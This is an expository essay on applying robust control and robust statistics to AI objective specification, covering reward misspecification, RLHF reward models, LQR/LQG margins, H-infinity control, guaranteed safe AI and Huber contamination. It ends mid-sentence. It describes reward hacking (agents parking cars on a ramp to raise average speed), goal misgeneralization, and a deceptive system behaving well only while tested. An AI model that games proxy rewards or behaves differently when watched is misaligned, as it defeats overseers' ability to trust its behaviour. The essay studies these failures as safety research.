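# Robust control and robust statistics as tools for specifying AI objectives

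## The problem of a wrong objective and what a guarantee would have to say

Robust control and robust statistics are mathematical methods for making decisions that hold up when some of their assumptions are false. Robust control is part of control engineering, the field behind autopilots and thermostats, and produces controllers that keep working when a machine behaves somewhat differently from the engineer's model of it. Robust statistics produces estimates that stay near the truth when some of the data are bad. Both offer worst-case guarantees. The designer states beforehand which errors could occur, and a theorem then covers all of them, including the most damaging.

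AI safety researchers have tried to apply these tools to the objectives of AI systems. A system that learns by trial and error needs a numerical objective, and people seldom manage to write down the one they actually want. A self-driving car's objective, for example, would have to weigh arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic law against one another, though many such factors are hard to measure (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, *Correlated Proxies*). The goal itself is uncertain here, whereas in the usual engineering problem only the machine is, so it is not obvious that a worst-case theorem is still of much use.

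### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an *agent* repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. For example, the agent might control a few automated cars on a busy highway. The state is the positions and speeds of the cars, the action is how hard each automated car accelerates or brakes, and the reward might be the average speed of all traffic at that moment.

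The standard formal description is the *Markov decision process*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, T, I, R, \gamma)$: the states, the actions, a transition function $T$ with the probabilities of each next state, a distribution $I$ over starting states, the reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the history before them. The agent's aim is a high *expected return*, the discounted sum of its rewards averaged over chance. In the normalized form that Laidlaw and colleagues use, this is

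$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The right-hand form is more useful because it writes the return as a weighted average of rewards, where the weight $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The policy affects the return only through these weights. An error in the reward function is therefore harmless if it is confined to state-action pairs the policy never visits, but it can do a great deal of harm if training shifts weight onto those pairs.

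### Rewards learned from comparisons

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models learn a reward from people's judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in its title (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and use them to fit a *reward model* that gives any answer a score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well. Developers now combine RLHF with imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. In RLHF, the decision process has a single step, in which the state is the prompt $x$ and the action is the whole answer $y$.

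The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

An answer has a 50% chance of being chosen over one with the same score, a 73% chance if its score is one point higher, and a 95% chance if its score is three points higher. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters $\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimizing the average of $-\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$, where $y_c$ is the answer the person chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected.

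All of this rests on a modelling assumption, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes explicit. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the assumption allows only transitive preferences that a single number can express. If a group of raters prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores fits their preferences.

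The language model then trains on the objective

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

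### Three errors on one highway

The *intended reward* is the reward function that would express what the designer wants, and it is usually unknown. The *proxy reward* is the written or learned function that the agent trains on. Suppose a city wants short commutes and rewards its highway controller for average speed. This is a reasonable choice because fast traffic and short commutes go together in ordinary driving. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020) lists several rewards for traffic signals that use the average speed of vehicles within sensor range.

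Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained controllers of different sizes on this proxy in a simulated highway where cars merge from an on-ramp. Small neural networks found the sensible policy, in which the automated cars merge and slow the others slightly. Larger networks held the automated cars on the ramp indefinitely. This raised average speed, because cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, but it also raised the average commute, because some passengers never arrived. This is a *misspecified reward*, meaning that the formula itself is wrong. In this case the city measured the wrong quantity. Pan and colleagues also built proxies that put the wrong weights on the right quantities, and proxies that covered too small an area (for example, monitoring speed only on highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets). Five of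 their nine proxies, across four simulated environments, led to a drop in the intended reward.

The size of the loss can be startling. Laidlaw and colleagues took the intended reward to be minus the total commute time and compared a controller trained on average speed with one that imitates human drivers. The imitator scored −2.28 thousand. The trained controller scored −57.38 thousand, about 25 times worse, while a controller trained directly on commute time reached −0.93 thousand. An agent that raises the proxy reward while doing worse on the intended reward than a reference policy does is *reward hacking*. (Laidlaw and colleagues add a condition on the proxy, that it must correlate with the intended reward in the situations the reference policy visits.)

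A proxy is harmless if improving it never makes the real outcome worse. Skalse and colleagues proved that imperfect proxies are almost never harmless. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is harmless only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Harmless simplifications do exist when the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, but a small change can make them harmful. In their example, a household robot can clean any subset of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking, but one that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

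*Faulty feedback* can arise when the city replaces its formulas with residents' comparisons of rush-hour recordings. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for some inconsistency because it predicts probabilities, but errors that don't follow the formula can distort the fitted reward. If residents accidentally press the wrong button 10% of the time, a true gap of three points between two recordings produces 86% agreement instead of 95%, and the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.8, but the ranking stays the same. If residents who live beside the highway vote as a bloc for every recording with a blocked ramp, their errors all favor the same outcome, and the fitted reward may favor blocked ramps too. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) is one of many attempts to fit a reward model to unreliable labels.

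*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in training and those in deployment. Even with the right reward and honest feedback, a traffic-signal controller trained on ordinary weekdays can fail on a holiday. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) tests for this by training a controller on average weekday traffic and then running it with demand 15% higher and 15% lower.

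Training can itself cause the shift, because it changes what the agent does and therefore which situations it meets. Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed and commute time agree well in the situations that human-like driving produces. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the same two quantities, on the same kind of merging highway, when they sampled from the agents they were training. The two set-ups differ in detail, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with a proxy that works in the situations designers checked and fails in those that optimization produces. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes the same mechanism in language models, where optimization changes which answers the model gives and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate.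 In practice, the three errors therefore occur together, and a misspecified reward may do no damage until training brings the agent into new situations.

### The form of a guarantee

Worst-case guarantees in all these fields share one form. For a policy $\pi$, an *uncertainty set* $U$, a loss $L$ and a number $b$,

$$\text{for every } u \in U: \quad L(\pi, u) \le b.$$

The set contains the possibilities the designer has decided to take seriously, such as machines, datasets, reward functions or probability distributions. The loss defines what counts as doing badly, and the bound limits how badly the system can do. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) uses a yes-or-no version. It defines a controller as robust if some characteristic, such as stability, holds for every machine in a set, so calling a controller "robust" means nothing until the engineer has named the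 set and the characteristic.

Suppose an engineer proves that no driver waits longer than four minutes at the lights for any demand between 85% and 115% of the weekday average. The proof covers every level of demand in that range, while a test at three levels is evidence but does not cover the levels in between. If demand reaches 140% on the night of a concert, the theorem puts no limit on the wait, which may be four minutes or forty. This restriction is explicit in the literature on robust optimization, the general mathematics of such problems. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, list among its basic assumptions that the decision maker answers for the consequences "when, and only when" the actual data lie in the specified set of possible data. The user has to supply that set. Outside it, according to *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization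 Methods* (2020), the constraints may or may not hold.

The same form applies to a wrong goal. Let $U$ contain every reward function that differs from the proxy by at most $c$ in every state and action. Let the loss be *regret*, the amount by which a policy's return falls short of the best policy's return for the same reward and environment. Because the normalized return is a weighted average of rewards, switching from the proxy to any reward in $U$ changes a policy's return by at most $c$. The proxy return can therefore be up to $c$ too high for the policy that is best under the proxy and up to $c$ too low for the policy that is best under the intended reward, so the first policy's regret is at most $2c$. This bound requires knowing only that the intended reward is in $U$.

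This bound may not help in the highway example. Laidlaw and colleagues report that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy and the intended reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states. If $c$ is large enough for the set to include the intended reward in such cases, a regret bound of $2c$ rules out nothing of interest. If $c$ is small, the intended reward lies outside the set.

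### Five positions and three questions

Researchers who want guarantees of this form disagree about what to put in $U$. The five main positions differ in what they treat as uncertain.

1. Robust control treats the environment as uncertain, meaning the machine's behavior and the disturbances that act on it, and takes the goal as known.
2. Robust statistics, applied to human feedback, treats the data as uncertain: a bounded fraction of the judgments may be arbitrary or even malicious, and nobody knows which.
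3. Optimization against the worst plausible reward treats the reward function as uncertain and looks for the policy with the highest *worst-case value*, the lowest expected return it gets over the set.
4. Regret-based methods treat as uncertain both which reward or environment the agent will face and how well any policy could do there, so they limit the shortfall from the best available policy.
5. A more radical program treats it as uncertain whether any of the learner's models is true, and replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary statistics with a *credal set*, a closed convex set of distributions.

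The choice between them depends largely on three questions, one of which is whether $U$ contains the truth. An engineer can at least experiment on the machine. Doyle and colleagues describe repeating a measurement several times and drawing the set wide enough to cover all the results, though they add that a "leap of faith" always remains. There is no comparable way to measure what a designer wants in situations the designer has never considered. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which takes the worst-plausible-reward approach, simply assumes that the true reward lies in its set.

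The obvious remedy is a larger set, but this often lowers *nominal performance*, the policy's performance when the assumed model or reward is exactly right, because a policy that must do tolerably under more possibilities can exploit fewer of them. Doyle and colleagues call a controller conservative if it suits an unnecessarily large set and a better one may exist for the smaller set that matters. In the extreme case, where $U$ contains some reward function and its exact opposite, no policy can guarantee a return above zero, because every gain under one reward is an equal loss under the other.

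A trained agent may not inherit the guarantee. The theorems concern a policy that solves an optimization problem, whereas training produces a neural network through many small adjustments. Wang and colleagues derive their exact solutions for a policy that can choose its answers to each prompt separately, and they acknowledge that a real language model cannot, since the same parameters shape its answers to many prompts. The highway experiments suggest that this gap matters, because with the same proxy and the same road, one size of network merged and another parked on the ramp. Even an agent trained on a correct reward may competently pursue an unintended goal in new situations. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, and no bound on the error in the reward function rules it out.

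## The case for robust control

In robust control, an engineer knows what a system should do but not exactly how it will respond. Engineers call the system the *plant*, and the device or program that steers it the *controller*. Suppose a city puts a traffic light on an on-ramp to keep the highway from clogging. The highway is the plant, and the controller reads traffic density from road sensors and releases fewer cars when the density is above a target. This is *feedback*, because each measurement determines an action that changes the next measurement.

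Feedback corrects for things nobody predicted, such as a rush of cars from a stadium, but it can also cause problems. If cars take a minute to travel from the light to the sensors, the controller keeps cutting the flow after it has cut enough, then keeps raising it after it has raised it enough, and the highway can swing between jammed and empty. An engineer whose model omits the delay won't predict this. According to Johansson's *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, such *unmodeled dynamics* arise because the engineer either doesn't understand that part of the plant or leaves it out to simplify the model.

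### The small-gain theorem

The engineer doesn't need to know what the model lacks, provided there is a bound on its size. Size here means *gain*. If an engineer feeds a sine wave into a stable linear system, a sine wave of the same frequency comes out, larger or smaller and shifted in time. The gain at that frequency is the ratio of the two sizes, and the *H-infinity norm* is the largest gain at any frequency $\omega$:

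$$\|M\|_\infty = \max_\omega |M(j\omega)|.$$

Let $\Delta$ be the model error, which is itself a system with an input and an output. Let $M$ be the rest of the loop, the model and the controller together, or the system "as seen by" the error in the phrase of Frazzoli (2011), in *Robust Stability*. The output of each feeds the other. Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund University, give the *small-gain theorem* with an adjustable constant $\gamma$. If $M$ is stable, then

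$$\text{the loop is stable for every stable } \Delta \text{ with } \|\Delta\|_\infty < \tfrac{1}{\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \|M\|_\infty \le \gamma.$$

Suppose $M$ has gain 4 and the error has gain 0.2. A signal of size 1 that enters the error comes out no larger than 0.2, and $M$ returns it no larger than 0.8. After a second trip around the loop it is at most 0.64, and it dies away as the trips continue. The same happens for every error with a gain below 1/4, because four times such a gain is less than 1. An error with a gain of exactly 1/4 can keep a signal going forever, because $M$ amplifies some sine wave by 4, and the error can shrink that wave to a quarter of its size and delay it by just enough that it returns unchanged after each trip.

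NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, includes a proof that constructs a modeling error that destabilizes the system, so engineers can try that error in a detailed simulation. In one of its examples, the model may be off by 10% for slow signals and by much more for fast ones. A slow controller gives the loop around the error a peak gain of 0.3, so it tolerates errors up to 3.3 times as large as the engineer allowed for. A controller about five times faster is stable on the assumed model, but its peak gain is 1.4, and an error 70% as large as the engineer allowed for makes it oscillate.

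The theorem is attractive for AI safety because it requires little knowledge of the error. The engineer needs only a bound on the error's gain, and the guarantee then covers every stable linear error within that bound, including ones nobody anticipated.

### A regulator with guaranteed margins

The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) is a controller that minimizes an explicit cost. The engineer describes the plant with a linear equation and the objective with two matrices, $Q$ and $R$:

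$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu, \qquad J = \int_0^\infty \big(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\big)\,dt.$$

Here $x$ is the state, measured as a departure from its target, $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change, and $u$ is the control action. $Q$ sets the penalty on each departure and $R$ the penalty on each action, so $J$ acts as a negative reward. The best controller is a fixed multiple of the state, $u = -Kx$, with $K = R^{-1}B^\top P$, where $P$ solves the *Riccati equation* $A^\top P + PA - PBR^{-1}B^\top P + Q = 0$.

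When the state is a single number, the problem can be solved by hand. Let $x$ be the amount by which the density of cars exceeds its target, and suppose this excess grows on its own because dense traffic clears slowly, so that $\dot{x} = x + u$. With the cost $3x^2 + u^2$, the Riccati equation becomes $2P - P^2 + 3 = 0$, which gives $P = K = 3$. The control is then $u = -3x$, so $\dot{x} = -2x$ and the excess decays to zero.

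Suppose the light is less effective than the model assumes, and only a fraction $m$ of each correction reaches the highway. Then $\dot{x} = (1 - 3m)x$, which is stable as long as $m$ is above one third. Other weights change this limit but never raise it above one half. If $q$ and $r$ are the weights on $x^2$ and $u^2$, the best gain is $1 + \sqrt{1 + q/r}$, which is never below 2, so half of the correction is always at least enough to cancel the growth.

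For any LQR design that measures the whole state, the loop remains stable if its gain changes by any factor from one half to infinity, or if its phase shifts by up to 60 degrees, a lag of one sixth of a cycle. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, add the condition that the cost contains no term multiplying state by action. For a plant with one input, both margins follow from one inequality,

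$$|1 + L(j\omega)| \ge 1 \quad \text{at every frequency},$$

where $L$ is the factor by which a sine wave changes on one trip around the loop. Factors of this kind are complex numbers, and trouble starts at $L = -1$, where the wave returns at full strength and in step with itself. The inequality keeps $L$ outside a circle of radius 1 around that point. The circle covers the real axis from $-2$ to $0$, so wherever $L$ crosses the negative axis it does so at $-2$ or beyond, and the gain would have to halve to bring the crossing to $-1$. Points of size 1 outside the circle are at least 60 degrees from $-1$, because the nearest ones form an equilateral triangle with $-1$ and the origin.

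These are generous margins, and the engineer gets them without asking for them.

### How the margins vanish

The LQR controller must measure the entire state, but real sensors measure only part of it, with noise. The standard remedy in the 1960s and 1970s was to estimate the state with a *Kalman filter*, which combines the model's predictions with the measurements, and apply the LQR gain to the estimate. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, this combination, called LQG, has the lowest expected cost of any controller.

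In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle, later one of the authors of *Feedback Control Theory*, asked what margins LQG guarantees, and showed by a counterexample that it guarantees none. The plant has only two states:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v,$$

where $y$ is the one measurement and $w$ and $v$ are noise. The cost is $q(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$, and $\sigma$ is the intensity of $w$. If the true effect of the control is $m$ times the modeled effect, stability requires

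$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{fd}, \qquad f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \quad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

With $q = \sigma = 1$, the loop fails if the control is about 6% stronger than the model assumes, or 8% weaker. With both at 10,000, it fails if the control is just 0.01% stronger. An LQR controller for the same plant, with the full state available, would tolerate any excess.

The filter is the weak point because its predictions use the modeled effect of each action. When the real effect differs, the estimate has an error that depends on the controller's own actions, and high gains amplify it. In Doyle's example, lowering the penalty on control and raising the assumed noise level both make the design more fragile, though engineers had treated them as rough ways to make a design less sensitive. Some LQG designs may still be robust, but engineers have to check the margins of each one. MIT's course notes *Loop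 Transfer Recovery* warn against direct LQG design partly for this reason.

### The disturbance as an opponent

H-infinity control minimizes the worst-case gain. Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, objected that older methods require one known disturbance spectrum or one random process with known statistics. In many practical problems, the engineer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. Zames's example is audio equipment, where the disturbance is often one of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz. He treated an uncertain plant similarly, as any member of a "ball" of plants around a nominal one. Zames and Francis (1983), in *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness*, used a weighted H-infinity norm to measure both sensitivity to disturbances and robustness to changes in the plant.

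The problem can also take the form of a game. An imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance $w$ to do as much damage as possible but pays for its size, and the designer chooses the control $u$. On the highway, with $\dot{x} = x + u + w$, they compete over

$$\min_u \max_w \int_0^\infty \big(3x^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2 w^2\big)\,dt.$$

If the designer can keep this at or below zero from a standing start, then no disturbance can produce a total cost of more than $\gamma^2$ times its own energy. The solution is again $u = -Px$, with an extra term in the Riccati equation for the opponent:

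$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big)P^2 - 2P - 3 = 0.$$

When $\gamma$ is infinite, the penalty on disturbances is so large that the opponent uses none, and the solution is the LQR gain of 3. That controller amplifies the worst disturbance by a factor of 1.73, measured as the square root of cost over disturbance energy. Setting $\gamma = 1.5$ keeps the factor to at most 1.5 and raises the gain to about 4.74. At $\gamma = 1$ the equation has no positive solution, because no controller can achieve that bound.

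In 1989 Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis extended this to partial and noisy measurements, the case where LQG had lost its margins. Their method solves two Riccati equations, one for control and one for estimation, and checks a condition that couples them. The designer now chooses the bound in advance, although protection at some frequencies generally reduces performance at others.

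### The argument for control theory in alignment

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Much of that research, in Perrier's view, consists of observations about particular models, with too little formal structure to generalize the results or compare techniques. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, can show that a model behaved well under the conditions tested, but not that it will behave well under others. Robust control was developed to keep performance acceptable under dynamics and inputs that the designer did not foresee.

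Perrier also proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, which runs from physical hardware through training and model outputs up to society. Researchers would state what they can measure and adjust at each layer, and give each layer a guarantee, such as a bound on its gain, that the layer above can rely on. This repeatedly applies the reasoning behind the small-gain theorem. Critics argue that large language models' billions of parameters and highly nonlinear behavior rule out such methods. Perrier replies that robust and stochastic control exist for systems that nobody can model fully, and that even approximate models can give useful bounds.

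In the paper's toy example, the plant is a neural network in training. Its weights $w_t$ change according to $w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t$, where $u_t$ is the update the engineer chooses and $\xi_t$ is noise. A behavioral score, such as toxicity, is a linear function of the weights plus more noise, $y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t$. Perrier estimates the weights from the score with a Kalman filter and applies an LQR gain to the estimate.

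This is an LQG design. As Perrier notes, its estimator and controller together have the lowest expected cost if the model is exact. By Doyle's result, they have no guaranteed stability margin if it isn't. The model can't be exact, because a real network's toxicity score is not a linear function of its weights. An H-infinity design would suit the argument better, but someone would still have to bound the gain of the difference between a language model and its linear approximation.

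### Guaranteed safe AI

A more developed program is called *guaranteed safe AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the approach among its priorities.

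Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also assumes that deployment resembles the test, and a deceptive system could recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Other branches of engineering have moved beyond relying on such tests. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want developers of dangerous AI systems to bear a similar burden of proof.

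The resemblance to robust control is closest in the world model. Because nobody can predict people exactly, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list a set of possible behaviors for each person and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. This is an uncertainty set like those in robust control, but it describes people instead of the plant. They also note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proven safe for $n$ steps is actually safe with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This bound weakens quickly over long horizons, falling to about 37% after a thousand steps when $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand.

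They rank each component by the safety it would provide. The ranking for world models runs from having no model, through black-box simulators, to models with a proof that they faithfully simplify the laws of physics. The ranking for verifiers runs from informal tests to proofs short enough for people to read. They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI system might have an accurate model that people can neither extract nor audit. It could also do a lot of damage with a model that is accurate only about the parts of the world its plan uses.

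The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to build the tools through its Safeguarded AI program, which has £59 million in backing, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

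The plan has since changed substantially. In November 2025 the program stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI. David Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple is now an adviser, and Nora Ammann runs the program. In the program's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she reports moving the £18 million for specialized AI into software for mathematical modelling and proof, and judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA also canceled a second round of funding for cyber-physical applications and put cybersecurity first. The program is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page shows rolling funding still open for security work.

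So the program is still viable, but with a narrower aim. Its best precedent, in the same area, is a US defense research project that verified software components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. The components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

### Robust pursuit of the wrong cost

Every theorem above takes the cost as given. The LQR margins hold for any admissible $Q$ and $R$, including wrong ones, so they can't be used to tell which are right. Suppose the city's cost should count drivers waiting on the ramp, but both $3x^2 + u^2$ and $120x^2 + u^2$ leave them out. The second cost gives a gain of 12 instead of 3, so its controller holds back far more cars for the same excess density. That controller is also more robust, because it stays stable until the light loses eleven twelfths of its effect, compared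 with two thirds for the first. A city that compared only stability margins would therefore choose the controller that is worse for the drivers on the ramp.

The game behind H-infinity control has the same limitation. The opponent may choose any disturbance, but the designer has already written the formula they compete over, and no disturbance can reveal that the formula was wrong. Similarly, if a thermostat's sensor reads two degrees high, a better controller just keeps the room more steadily at two degrees too cold. In the highway experiments of Pan and colleagues, the larger networks also pursued the wrong goal more effectively.

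Perrier hopes that control theory's precise treatment of objectives and constraints will give designers a more rigorous way to write rewards, but the toy example doesn't support this. One version penalizes the distance between the network's weights and a target $w^\star$, but an engineer who knew the weights of a well-behaved model could just install them. In the other version, the controller keeps a score near a target somebody chose. If the toxicity classifier misclassifies a dialect as abuse, the controller will suppress the dialect, and the Kalman filter will help it do so despite noise.

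Perrier considers the objection that formalizing human values tends to lead to reward hacking, and answers that this applies to every approach based on optimization. That is true, but it gives no reason to prefer control theory. Perrier also answers that minimax and game-theoretic methods can account for attempts to game the specification. They can if the opponent may choose the objective as well as the disturbance, and if somebody can say which objectives to include.

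Dalrymple and colleagues concede most of this. They expect proxies for ideas like "harm" to diverge from what they stand for when a system optimizes them, and conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system is a strong planner. No one knows how to write the specification at the top of their scale, which would cover everything people might want in every context. They too reply that other approaches face the same difficulty. But the difficulty matters more in a program that offers proofs, because any error in the specification carries over into a result presented as mathematically certain. Similarly, Ammann observes that as proof-writing scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will have to audit those most carefully.

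A partial remedy is to ask for less. A safety specification in this sense must have a level at which the system satisfies it completely, so that further optimization gains nothing. A regulator works the same way, since its cost is zero at the target. A highway controller that maximizes average speed can always gain by keeping another car on the ramp, whereas one that only has to keep the average above 50 kilometers per hour gains nothing more once it does so. The second controller may still block the ramp if that is the easiest way to reach 50, so the remedy limits how far the system optimizes a bad proxy but doesn't correct the proxy.

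The remedy works best where the specification forbids a particular event and constrains nothing else. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. These specifications are short enough to check by eye. ARIA's turn toward cybersecurity leads to problems of this kind, although its stated reasons are the pace of AI progress and the urgency of defending against cyberattacks. Solving such problems would not specify a general-purpose assistant's objectives.

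### Which costs fit a given controller

Control theory has results about objectives. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) reversed the usual problem and asked which cost functions make a given controller optimal. He assumed a linear plant and controller that do not change over time, a measurable state, a quadratic cost function and a single control input.

For the highway with $\dot{x} = x + u$, solving the LQR formula backwards gives

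$$\frac{q}{r} = K(K - 2).$$

A gain of 3 implies a ratio of 3, so the cost must be $3x^2 + u^2$ or a multiple of it. A gain of 1.5 also stabilizes the highway, but it implies a ratio of $-0.75$. A negative weight would reward congestion, so this controller isn't optimal for any permitted cost. The general test is the inequality $|1 + L(j\omega)| \ge 1$, which also gives the LQR margins, so a stabilizing controller with smaller margins can't be optimal for any such cost.

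This could help us infer a designer's goals from the controller alone only if we define costs narrowly. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the cost may also include products of state and action, every linear feedback of this kind is optimal for some cost. For the gain of 1.5, one such cost is $(u + 1.5x)^2$, which is zero only when the action is $u = -1.5x$, as the controller already prescribes. With costs this flexible, we can't infer anything about what the designer wanted from the fact that a controller is optimal for some cost.

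Even within Kalman's narrower class, a controller for a plant with more than one state usually fits many different costs. With ten states and one input, the controller consists of 10 numbers and the matrix $Q$ of 55. Two states are enough to see the difficulty. On a quieter highway, let $x$ again be excess density and let $z$ be the flow from the ramp above its normal level. Excess cars clear at a rate $c$, and the controller changes the flow gradually:

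$$\dot{x} = -cx + z, \qquad \dot{z} = u.$$

On an ordinary day $c = 1$, and the costs $7x^2 + 2z^2 + u^2$ and $5x^2 + 2xz + 2z^2 + u^2$ have the same best controller, $u = -x - 2z$. The first cost minus the second is $2x^2 - 2xz$, which is the rate at which $x^2$ falls. For any controller that clears the congestion, this difference adds up over time to the starting value of $x^2$, which no controller can change. Both costs therefore rank these controllers in the same order, so the ambiguity is harmless on this highway.

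Then a crash downstream stops the excess from clearing, and $c$ drops to 0. The best controller under the first cost is now about $u = -2.65x - 2.70z$, and under the second about $u = -2.24x - 2.54z$. An observer who knew the original controller perfectly, and knew it was optimal, still couldn't tell which of these the city would want. Reward learning has the same problem in a harder form. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, most sources of data about people's preferences can't identify a single reward function even with unlimited data, and many learning algorithms are very sensitive to their assumptions about how the data are generated.

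## The case for treating bad feedback as contaminated data

Robust control assumes that someone has already written the objective. In reward learning, the objective comes from people's judgments, and the guarantees of robust statistics require only an upper limit on the share of bad judgments. A city that learns a controller's reward from residents' comparisons might assume that at most 10% of the comparisons are unreliable. If that assumption is correct, the guarantees hold whether the residents who gave the unreliable comparisons were careless or bribed.

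### Huber's model

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber described contaminated data as draws from a mixture,

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q.$$

$P$ is the distribution the analyst wants to learn about, $\varepsilon$ is the share of contamination, and $Q$ can be any distribution. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) also describes a stronger version, in which an adversary inspects the clean sample and then replaces up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it with arbitrary points.

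Suppose residents rate the noise from a highway. Honest ratings follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and 10% of the ratings are arbitrary. If the bad ratings are all 1,000, the average of all ratings is 145, and larger bad ratings can push it as high as anyone likes. The median is much safer. The worst case puts every bad rating on one side, say above the median. The half of the data below the median is then entirely honest, so the median lies $b$ standard deviations above the true mean, where

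$$0.9\,\Phi(b) = 0.5$$

and $\Phi(b)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below that point. The solution is $b \approx 0.14$. With enough ratings to make chance variation negligible, the median is at most 51.4, whatever the bad ratings are.

No other estimator has a smaller worst-case bias. Two normal populations with means of 48.6 and 51.4 overlap so much that a suitable 10% contamination of each can give them the same distribution of ratings. An analyst then can't tell them apart with any amount of data, so any estimate is wrong by at least 1.4 for one of the populations. The *minimax bias*, the smallest worst-case bias any estimator can achieve, is therefore 0.14 standard deviations. Diakonikolas and Kane use the same argument to show that contamination leaves an error at least proportional to $\varepsilon$, which more data cannot remove.

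Two other measures describe how an estimator $T$ responds to bad data. The *influence function* gives the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at a single value $x$:

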